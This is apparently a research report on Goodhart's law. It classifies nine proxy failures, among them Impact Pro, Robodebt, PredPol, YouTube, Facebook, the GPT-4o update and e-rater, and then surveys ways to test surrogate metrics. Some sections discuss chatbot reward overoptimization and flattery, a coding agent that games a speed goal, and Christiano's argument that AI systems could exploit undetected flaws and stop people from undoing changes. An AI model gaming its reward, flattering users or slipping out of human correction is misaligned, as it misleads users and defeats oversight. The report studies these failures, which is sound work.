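Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses a looser definition that would include both cases. It covers any intervention that disappoints us and that we would have chosen differently had we known better. The typology separates three situations. In a learning failure, people learned the relationship wrong. In a transfer failure, they learned it correctly but it later went out of date. In a non-interference failure, their own intervention broke it. The cost and averaged-income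 cases would both be learning failures.

The strict definition is more useful here because it identifies cases where easing the optimization pressure would not help, though the choice between the definitions is partly about wording. In Optum's test, changing only the label removed most of the measured bias.

### Policing and the loop in its data

Arrests and recorded incidents were also poor measures from the start. But patrols can make them even less accurate, so the strict definition fits part of this case.

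*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen to any label that depends on earlier decisions. For example, enrolling someone in a treatment program can raise their medical costs while improving their health. That probably mattered little for Impact Pro, because the hospital's program enrolled only 1.3% of patients. It matters much more when police use what officers find in an area to decide where to send them next.

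The PredPol case most closely fits the causal type of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so building many in one area can invalidate the model. Patrols similarly change the relationship between crime and recorded crime. The fit is imperfect because causal Goodhart usually involves someone trying to raise the proxy, and police departments using PredPol were not trying to record more crime.

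The label also applies only to place-based forecasts. COMPAS does not direct patrols, so its main problem is still that re-arrest differs from reoffending. Even for patrols, the evidence for the loop comes mostly from mathematics and simulations.

### Too much pressure, or just noise?

Chatbots, YouTube and social feeds are harder to classify because regressional and extremal effects can look alike at first. The proxy rises faster than the goal under both. The goal keeps rising under ordinary regressional Goodhart, but an extremal effect can make it fall.

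Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a chatbot against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the large model's scores first rose and then fell.

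In one method, the chatbot wrote many answers and the software kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. The large model's score, R, followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's behavior has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain has disappeared, and beyond it the answers are worse than before optimization.

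Gao and colleagues point out that simple bell-curve noise could not have made the goal fall. The remaining explanations are another Goodhart type and noise with more extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that such noise can also make the goal fall. A fall in the goal is therefore good evidence that a developer has optimized the proxy too hard, but it does not prove an extremal effect.

This experiment is the main reason to classify the chatbot failure as extremal. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is consistent with it, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no curve. Approval was also slightly biased toward flattery before any training.

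For YouTube, it isn't clear that performance on the real goal fell at all. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model that helps explain why this is hard to judge. Suppose we value two things, x and y, equally. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. A system that maximizes only x will end with x at about 4.25 and y at zero.

| Starting point | Total value at the start | Total value after maximizing x |
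|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Optimizing the same proxy to the same point does harm in the first row and a little good in the second. If x is watch time and y is everything else viewers care about, the effect of maximizing watch time depends on what YouTube offered before. Optimizing for watch time could have been much worse than the ideal and still better than optimizing for clicks.

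The evidence that quality fell is stronger for social feeds. Many Facebook users told the company in 2018 that their feeds had got worse, and some posts had scores as high as a billion, far too high to be a useful measure of quality. But Twitter's users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall and its political choices lower, so a single formula can work tolerably for most posts and fail for one kind. Facebook made a simpler mistake when it gave angry reactions five points. It counted a sign of dislike as approval, which was wrong however hard it optimized for the score.

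### Outsiders who pushed on the proxy

Links are the clearest case of Goodhart's law among the nine, because search engines made them worse evidence of quality by rewarding pages that had them.

Essay scoring fits nearly as well, since ETS found that e-rater agreed with human raters much less often on essays written to fool it. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies argues that "teaching to the test" is a failure to test for the outcomes one wants. That applies to e-rater, which never measured meaning. But the omission did limited damage until writers had a reason to exploit it, so both descriptions are correct. Coaching in mainland China is a weaker example, since the score gap existed before ETS used e-rater on the GRE.

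Zillow's sellers are harder to classify, because all they did was choose which offers to accept. They fit Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category, which covers people who worsen regressional effects by applying their own selection. But "adversarial" suggests a trick, and the sellers played none, so "regressional, made worse by sellers" is more accurate. Zillow's bad price forecast was a different problem, which Mateusz would call a transfer failure, because the market changed and would have done so even if Zillow had made no offers.

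### Objections to the four types

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, height remains as good a measure of ability among the tallest players as it was before. The post argues that the name is better kept for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy.

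Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this, writing that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed because nobody defined the original laws formally. They could answer that selection does weaken the correlation among the options that remain. The post addresses that answer but expresses doubt that this is what people mean by the term.

The objection seems right about the name. Goodhart's original remark was about a relationship that broke down when it was used for control, and Hennessy and Goodhart's later model is about people who manipulate the data, which is closer to the adversarial type. But the regressional type is still worth keeping in the list, because it predicts a specific disappointment that both Zillow and the companies on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard could have expected.

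A second objection is that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers a shop that buys links, a student who memorizes a paragraph and perhaps a homeowner with a damp basement. In a reply to the post, Manheim agreed that this category was less clear than the others and pointed to *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which classifies failures involving several parties. Manheim described its key point as being that each such failure could also happen with one party, and is brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

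This suggests giving each case two labels, one for who applied the pressure and one for how the proxy failed. A link farm is adversarial and causal, because the owner raises the proxy directly without improving the page. Zillow's losses from selection are regressional, and adversarial only in a loose sense.

The types also overlap, and authors define them differently. For Gao and colleagues, regressional Goodhart alone never reduces progress toward the goal when the noise is simple. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the types to AI systems that write code, uses "regressional" for a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure. Its example is an agent told to make a program fast, which, when pushed hard, writes fast code that is impossible to maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant might well call that failure extremal.

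John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, avoid the sorting problem by proposing one mechanism. They argue that whenever people reward or select on an imperfect proxy, pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though often only partly. This describes links and coached essays well, but not Impact Pro, where no such pressure made cost a worse measure of health.

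### What each label implies for the remedy

If the measure was wrong from the start, the remedy is a better measure. Neither secrecy nor gentler optimization would have corrected averaged income.

The remedy for regressional error is to discount the estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest type to beat and recommends "just use Bayes!", which means adjusting the estimate for what one already knows about its errors. Zillow needed a less obvious correction, because it had to estimate a home's value given that the owner had accepted its offer. More data also helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on more comparisons produced better results and less overoptimization.

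For extremal failures, people can limit how far the system pushes the proxy. Manheim suggests setting a standard to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. Another option is to set a minimum for whatever the proxy leaves out. In Neth's model, requiring y to stay at 3 or above lets x rise only to about 3.58, but the total becomes 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. This requires some way to measure y, and there may not be one. Penalizing a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior is a cruder limit. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the best score the chatbot could reach, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

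Identifying a causal failure requires an experiment in which someone changes the proxy and checks whether the goal changes too, because past correlations can't show this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressures and interventions it will later guide. For policing, that could mean sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, so that the records include areas the forecast would have left out.

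Adversarial failures call for protection from gaming. Manheim lists secret metrics, random weights and choosing the measure after people have acted, and warns that all three can seem unfair. Hennessy and Goodhart propose that the developer work out how people would alter their data in response to each candidate formula, then judge the formula on the altered data. This method doesn't depend on secrecy, but it works only if the developer can estimate how much money or effort the alterations would take.

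Mislabeling a failure can therefore do harm. Secrecy may protect a search engine from spammers, but Robodebt's recipients needed to know how the department had calculated their debts in order to dispute them.

### The view from measurement theory

Social scientists had tools for judging measures long before anyone applied Goodhart's law to software. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from automated systems come from confusing a construct, such as medical need or risk of reoffending, with the measure chosen for it. Each choice of measure rests on assumptions that developers should test before using the results.

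They divide the tests into reliability, or whether similar inputs give similar results, and construct validity, or whether the measure captures what it is supposed to. Construct validity has seven aspects in their account:

| Aspect | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures? |
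| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up things it should not? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

Cost would have failed several of these validity tests, including content validity, because it reflects access to care as well as health, and predictive validity, because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally sick. Arrests would fail the content test too. Jacobs and Wallach also warn about convergent validity. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other risk scores trained on arrests, which could give users false confidence.

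A reliability test could have exposed the fault in Robodebt's income averaging. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar fault in Universal Credit, a British benefit that counted the wages paid into a person's account during a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could seem to earn £2,000 a month. Checking whether the result changed with the window's starting date might have revealed the problem. A similar test of Robodebt could have changed the length of the averaging period. For someone who worked for half the year and then claimed benefits, averaging each half separately removes the false debt.

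This approach explains the first three cases better than Goodhart's law does, and without assuming any pressure on the metric. It is less helpful with links, which might have passed most of these tests in 1998. Consequential validity covers what happened next, and Jacobs and Wallach use it to discuss schools that taught to the test after districts began judging teachers by pupils' scores. But it only requires developers to consider the consequences of use, and the Goodhart types give more specific predictions of what those will be.

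### Whose goal did the proxy serve?

The people in charge may have wanted something other than the stated goal, though the analysis above assumes they wanted it and picked a poor measure. Watch time gave YouTube more chances to show ads, officials had promised large savings from Robodebt, and UnitedHealth Group said it had designed Impact Pro to predict cost. If revenue or savings was the real goal, the proxy may have worked as intended, and the failure was a conflict of interest that better statistics would not resolve.

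Manheim allows for this possibility. People in an organization may have incompatible goals, and a metric can be used for show or to hide the real grounds for a decision. In a less deliberate version, called surrogation, managers gradually forget that the measure and the goal are different. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* similarly argues that in recommendation systems, a target changes the behavior of the people who set it as well as the people it measures.

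Bad results for the public don't tell these explanations apart, and neither do bad results for the operator. Robodebt ended in refunds and compensation, but officials could have chosen it for its savings and been wrong about those too. More useful evidence would be:

- what decision makers knew, and whether they hid it
- what they did when the proxy and the stated goal conflicted
- whether they kept the proxy after someone offered a better one at little cost
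- whether they corrected errors that hurt other people as quickly as errors that hurt themselves

Robodebt's failure looks at least partly chosen. Lawyers had warned that averaging might be unlawful, and Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two officials had intentionally misled others about the program. The clearest evidence in Facebook's case is that Zuckerberg would not extend a change that limited false content if it materially reduced the engagement score, which put the proxy ahead of the goal the company had announced. But counting the angry reaction was probably a mistake even by Facebook's own standards, because users stayed just as active after the company stopped.

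Zillow's proxy was almost certainly mistaken, since the company lost its own money. Investors alleged that managers added to the algorithm's prices. If so, the managers chose to take a risk, but there is no sign that they wanted to overpay.

It is unclear what kind of failure Impact Pro was. Total cost was a questionable label even for a hospital that cared only about savings, which suggests it was chosen out of convention or convenience more than to serve a hidden aim. Optum also helped test a better label. Records showing whether Optum offered that label to hospitals, and whether they wanted it, would be better evidence of Optum's priorities than the original choice.

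## Tests that show when a metric no longer tracks its goal

Testing a proxy requires some measurement of the goal, even if it arrives late or covers only a few cases. Technology companies can often get one by running an experiment for longer. A welfare agency or police force may never learn whether it judged most people correctly, so it has to collect new evidence.

### Surrogates in medicine

Much of the theory comes from medicine, where a short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug extends life, so researchers measure tumor size instead.

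In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same surrogate value and the same characteristics before treatment, the outcome must not depend on whether they received the treatment. If two similar patients' tumors shrank equally, knowing which one took the drug should not help predict who will live longer. A drug that shrinks tumors but damages the heart fails this test.

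A good correlation is not enough. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate helps on average, yet the treatment does harm. This is called the surrogate paradox. Suppose a video site introduces autoplay, and its users fall into two groups:

| | 70% of users | 30% of users | Average |
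|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours watched per week because of autoplay | 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Change in yearly visits for each extra hour | +2 | −1 | +1.1 |
| Change in yearly visits because of autoplay | +0.2 | −2 | −0.46 |

Autoplay increases viewing, and an extra hour of viewing makes the average user visit more. But most of the viewing that autoplay adds comes from people who regret it and visit less, so total visits fall.

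*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, which is stricter than raising its average. Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people must do better than untreated ones. Checking the last condition requires measuring the long-term outcome in both groups, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

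A surrogate that is right on average can still hide harm to some people, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) proposes checking whether a surrogate stays aligned with the treatment's effect on individuals across a specified range of conditions, not just in the original study.

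### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. It uses an experiment to find how the treatment changed the short-term measures, and older records to find how those measures relate to the long-term outcome.

For example, suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in math goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.3 percentage point higher rate. The index predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

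This works under three assumptions:

- The treated and untreated groups are comparable once researchers adjust for known differences. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The short-term measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's criterion again.
- The short-term measures relate to the outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The second assumption is often doubtful. For example, smaller classes might improve social skills that raise later earnings but do not show up in test scores. Researchers cannot test this assumption with these data, because the data do not include both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt the third assumption.

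Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program with nine years of results from four locations. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and tried to predict them using records from the other three locations. With six quarters of data, the prediction came close to the true long-term effect. For employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate.

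A surrogate index can also do better than the raw measures that go into it. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, a company's estimates based on a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a targeting policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform what the company was already doing.

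### Why correlation across users can mislead

People with more free time watch more videos this week and are more likely to still be using the site next year. Viewing therefore predicts retention across users, even if getting someone to watch more does nothing to keep them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such hidden causes makes a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to account for them.

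Another test is to check whether the changes that raised the proxy in past experiments also raised the long-term metric. These experiments are usually A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product while the rest keep the old one.

Chance can distort this comparison too. If the group that gets the new version happens to include slightly more enthusiastic users, both viewing and return visits will look higher even if the new version has no effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate the problem with simulated data. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term metric have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the effects. The correlation a company would see is:

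(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

The proxy looks more than twice as well aligned with the goal as it is. The researchers call their example exaggerated, but many of the real metrics they studied had noise correlations of about 0.6. Their method estimates the noise within each experiment and removes its influence.

A simpler solution is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the long-term metric in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves but the noise is independent, so the noise no longer creates a false correlation between the two measured effects.

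### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A proxy also has to respond clearly enough for an experiment to detect a change. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine alignment and noise in one measure:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / effect variance)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric. The effect variance is how much the proxy's true effects vary between experiments. The noise variance shrinks as the experiment gets larger. The table compares two invented proxies. In a small experiment, the noise variance is 8 times the effect variance for one and 0.25 times for the other.

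| Proxy | r | Quality in a small experiment | Quality in one 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits in the first week | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small experiment and return visits in the large one, so no single proxy is best for every test. The researchers combined three metrics, with weights that depended on each test's size, and evaluated the combination on 307 past tests of a recommendation system. They scored it by how often it agreed with the long-term metric, minus how often it pointed the opposite way. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a combination with fixed weights.

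*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea to experiments large enough to measure the real metric directly. Its formula weights both metrics, and the proxy's weight depends partly on how well it tracked the real metric in past experiments. A very good proxy lets a company run more experiments with fewer users in each.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023), Zito, Greaves and colleagues built a proxy for the long-term number of daily users from over 300 experiments at Google, then checked it on more than 500 later ones. When the long-term number changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the number of daily users early in the experiment. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction, although this had happened in other analyses, in fewer than 1% of experiments.

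This is a strong result over the period measured. But the experiments used to build the proxy lasted 30 days, and "long-term" meant the average over the last seven days, so a harm that takes a year to appear would not have counted against the proxy.

### How often the sign reverses

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most did not think changes commonly help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The experts also found that complicated surrogates for a long-term metric often do little better than an early measurement of that metric.

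However, they found that reversals are more common for three kinds of change: changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and some changes to prices. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of its quality rules, including rules against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people fewer, more relevant notifications. Time on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

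The general finding is therefore less reassuring for the systems in this report. A company can probably trust a two-week test of a button's color, but engagement is most likely to mislead when a change affects content quality. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so they rarely learn whether those results would have lasted.

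### The Bing bug

Short-term metrics can improve when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better beside bad results.

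Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so both of their main goals seemed to be improving. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that cuts this to 9.8 sessions but raises queries per session to 2.25 produces about 22 queries, an apparent gain of 10% even though the user is coming back less often.

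Bing made sessions per user a key metric for judging experiments, because satisfied people return more often. It preferred fewer queries per session, provided that users found what they were looking for, since fewer queries could also mean that people had given up.

### Google's study of ad blindness

Showing more ads usually raises revenue immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. If Google showed 10% more ads and users gradually became 12% less likely to click on each one, total clicks would fall by about 3% (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

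A long A/B test does not isolate this learning, because the two groups still see different ads. Seasons and other updates also change the immediate effect of those ads, often by more than the effect of the learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions.

The first is to show both groups the same ads after the test ends. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned. But Google has to wait until the end of the test, often several months.

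The second solution gives results while the test is running. Each day, Google picks a different group of browsers that normally see the old ads and shows them the new ads for that day only. This group and the long-term group see the same ads that day, but only the long-term group has had weeks to get used to them. The difference in how often the two groups click measures how much the long-term group has learned so far.

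*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' willingness to click gradually settled at a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on before. Google used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term measures of ad quality. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

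Google reported that the cut was good for both users and the business. Only Google had the data, but it had little reason to invent a case for showing fewer ads. The method was limited because Google identified people by cookies, small files that track a browser, and could not follow anyone who deleted them. Each study also took about three months, so even Google had few examples to build its predictions from.

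### Guardrails and holdouts

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main metric. For example, a shopping site might reject a design that increases sales if it also makes more customers leave. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles at Bing that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. An automatic alert flagged the increase as suspiciously large. The alert was a sensible precaution after the bug, but this time the gain was real, and key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

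"Not significantly worse" can simply mean that a test was too small. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 16 × variance / difference² users in each group. Suppose 60% of users normally return the following month, and a company wants to detect a fall to 59.4%. The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so each group needs 16 × 0.24 / 0.006², or about 107,000 users.

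| Fall in retention | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 54% | 1,100 |
| 60% to 59.4% | 107,000 |
| 60% to 59.94% | 10.7 million |

With only 20,000 users in each group, the test would miss a fall to 59.4% about three times in four. If it measured a drop of 0.3 percentage points, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.7. The company should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept, and launch only if every value in the plausible range is better than that limit.

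Few companies can test every change on 21 million people, but they can detect the combined harm of many small changes with a long-term holdout, a random group of users who get none of the new features for months or years. If 50 launches each reduce retention by 0.06 points and the effects add up, retention falls from 60% to 57%. Detecting that drop takes about 4,300 users in each group.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook keeps a holdout group to measure the combined effect of its experiments. Zito and colleagues consider the best tool they have found for checking a proxy to be a holdout that covers every launch based on it. They also recalculate their proxy every five or six months, in case its relationship with the long-term metric has changed.

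Holdouts withhold real improvements from some users and force engineers to maintain old versions. They also do not show which launch did the damage, so the company has to test the features it suspects most separately.

### What experiments miss

Rare but severe harms are hard to detect even in very large tests. Suppose a chatbot update doubles the share of users who suffer a serious crisis each month, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. By the same rule, the company would need about 2.4 million users in each group, and it would find the problem only after about 24 extra people had been harmed. It would also need a way to learn about the crises, which may not appear in its records. Reviewing individual complaints and testing dangerous situations before launch are better suited to such cases.

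A test can also understate harm when effects spread between users. If a new feed makes some people post more angrily, for example, their friends in the comparison group see those posts too. Publishers and political parties may change what they write only after a new formula reaches everyone, as Facebook found after 2018. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users cannot capture how advertisers or publishers react. Assigning whole cities to one version or the other keeps more of these effects within one group, but it leaves far fewer units to compare.

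Guardrails can also become targets. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people who are active after seven days are usually still active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the early measure without creating lasting interest. Seven-day activity may have been a good surrogate for past changes, but it fails here because the notifications raise it in a different way.

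Training a system on a good check can be useful. While building their proxy, Zito and colleagues discovered several metrics that they then added to Google's machine-learning systems, and they report that the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience. But a metric used in training is no longer independent evidence of success, which is partly why OpenAI's user trial missed GPT-4o's flattery. A company needs to keep at least one measure of the goal out of both training and employees' performance targets.

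### When nobody records the goal

Often nobody ever records the true outcome of a public agency's decision. The agency can get the missing evidence from a random audit, in which people thoroughly investigate cases chosen by lottery. Suppose half of an agency's automated debts are wrong. If staff check 100 randomly chosen debts against payslips, they will probably find an error rate between 40% and 60%, which is more than enough to justify stopping the program. The audit has to use different evidence from the original decision. If the agency calculated a false debt by averaging someone's yearly income, repeating the calculation would only confirm it.

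An audit should also include cases the system did not flag. Otherwise it can show how many accusations were false, but not how much fraud the system missed or whether the system did better than chance. These checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, so they should start with a small request. Rare problems need larger samples. If 1% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, 100 checks will find none about a third of the time.

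Agencies can also collect new labels that do not depend on their earlier decisions. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a health organization that wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. It had blood sugar results only for patients whose doctors had tested them. Treating everyone else as healthy would have missed people with poor access to care. The organization instead trained a model on tested patients, used it to find untested people at high risk, and planned to send them home testing kits. In early results, the people the model identified were disproportionately patients of color and residents of poorer neighborhoods.

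The playbook sets out four steps for finding and correcting a bad label. The first is to list every algorithm the organization uses, including simple scoring rules, and make a senior person responsible for the list. The second is to write down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts. Some of the playbook's examples are:

| Use | What it should predict | What it predicts | Why they differ |
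|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face barriers to getting there |
| Emergency triage | Conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Predicting new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurance |

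Staff then group people by score and, at each score level, compare the average of the better measure across races or other groups. This comparison exposed the bias in Impact Pro's cost label. For emergency triage, the researchers had no ready-made measure, so they asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss and looked for those in patients' later records. The existing method caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

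The third step is to retrain the algorithm on a better label, collect new data if none exists, or stop using the algorithm if neither works. The fourth is to make the checks permanent, with a safe way for staff to report concerns, written records of what each algorithm predicts, and regular audits.

Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no automatic test can carry out the second step, because software cannot determine what an organization should have used it to predict. The better measure may be biased too, since diagnoses and blood pressure readings depend on access to a doctor. The playbook therefore recommends comparing the score with several measures that are likely to have different faults. If patients who are sicker by most of those measures get the same score as healthier patients, a flaw in any single measure is unlikely to explain the result.

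## Does industry's repair of bad proxies show that the risk is manageable?

YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and later added satisfaction surveys, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. Optimists take repairs like these as evidence that bad proxies are an ordinary engineering problem, which companies will keep solving as AI systems become more capable. Critics reply that people repair only the faults they notice, and that more capable systems may have faults that are harder to notice.

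### The case for optimism

Every proxy is imperfect, but a system can still be under control if people notice the flaws and correct them before they do serious damage. Users complain, journalists investigate, and companies that lose customers and money have a reason to fix the problem. A repair may create a new flaw, but the product can still improve overall. Spammers have exploited Google's rankings for more than two decades, and people still find the search engine useful.

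The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used optimization method in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he stopped using the method to plan his meals. It did no harm because he could see that its answers were absurd and did not have to follow them.

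Donald Hobson makes a similar argument about AI in a comment on *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that systems that learn by trial and error have to make mistakes before they learn to avoid them, so their mistakes would cause public outcry while people could still turn them off. He therefore expects any mismatch between their goals and ours to stay fairly small, unless someone builds a far more capable system in the meantime.

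### Faults that nobody sees

Christiano agrees that repair will work for a while, as people recognize problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

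Christiano thinks machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies for raising a measured number. As the systems become too complex for people to understand, people will also have to repair them by trial and error, judging the repairs by another measured number. For example, a police force might judge its reforms by whether complaints fall, but complaints could fall either because officers behave better or because the force suppresses complaints.

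In one of Hobson's own examples of the danger, a system told to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, so fewer people report crimes. People soon notice and fix this, but after many such fixes, the system finds a method that nobody notices.

Suppose a system has ten ways to raise its score without achieving the goal, and its inspectors can detect eight of them. Once those eight are fixed, the inspectors will find nothing wrong, but if the system is still under pressure to raise its score, it will rely on the remaining two. Dantzig noticed the vinegar, but he might have missed a slight shortage of one vitamin in the diet.

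Alignment researchers have had a similar argument about training on human ratings. Critics say this training hides faults, because a chatbot earns the same reward for a correct answer as for a wrong one that raters believe. Defenders reply that a method can fix many faults while hiding a few, which may be enough if alignment turns out to be only moderately hard.

Christiano's median expectation, stated in the comments, is that people will align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve AI further and largely reverse damage such as that from Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such damage, Shulman would expect them to lose nearly all control over the future.

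In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Christiano explained how people might lose that power. If AI systems collectively became much more powerful than humans, they could stop people from undoing the changes, and most of those doing the world's work would not want those changes undone.

### How the nine faults came to light

The table compares the nine cases. The times have different starting points, because the public record often does not show when a fault began.

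| Case | Who exposed the fault | How long it took | What changed | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Pro | Outside researchers | At least 4 years from the patient data to the study | Optum tested a better label, with no confirmed rollout | No, patients had already missed extra care |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then recipients and tribunals | Lawyers warned in 2014, and averaging ended in 2019 | The government stopped averaging and refunded debts | Mostly for the money, not for the distress or deaths |
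| Policing | Outside researchers and journalists | About 5 years from the first Los Angeles trials to the 2016 studies | Several departments dropped PredPol | Not if it led to a search or time in jail |
| YouTube | Staff and users | 4 to 5 years from watch time to surveys | New objectives, then limits on borderline videos | Yes for rankings, not for viewers' time |
| Facebook's feed | Staff, publishers and parties | Months to notice, about 2 years to a partial fix | Lower weights for some reshares and reactions | Yes for rankings, unclear for politics |
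| GPT-4o update | Users | 2 days to the first fix | OpenAI restored the previous version | Yes for the model, not always for decisions based on its advice |
| e-rater | Experts invited by ETS, later Perelman | About 2 years to the first test by experts | Filters for repetition and nonsense | Yes for scores, rarely for admissions decisions |
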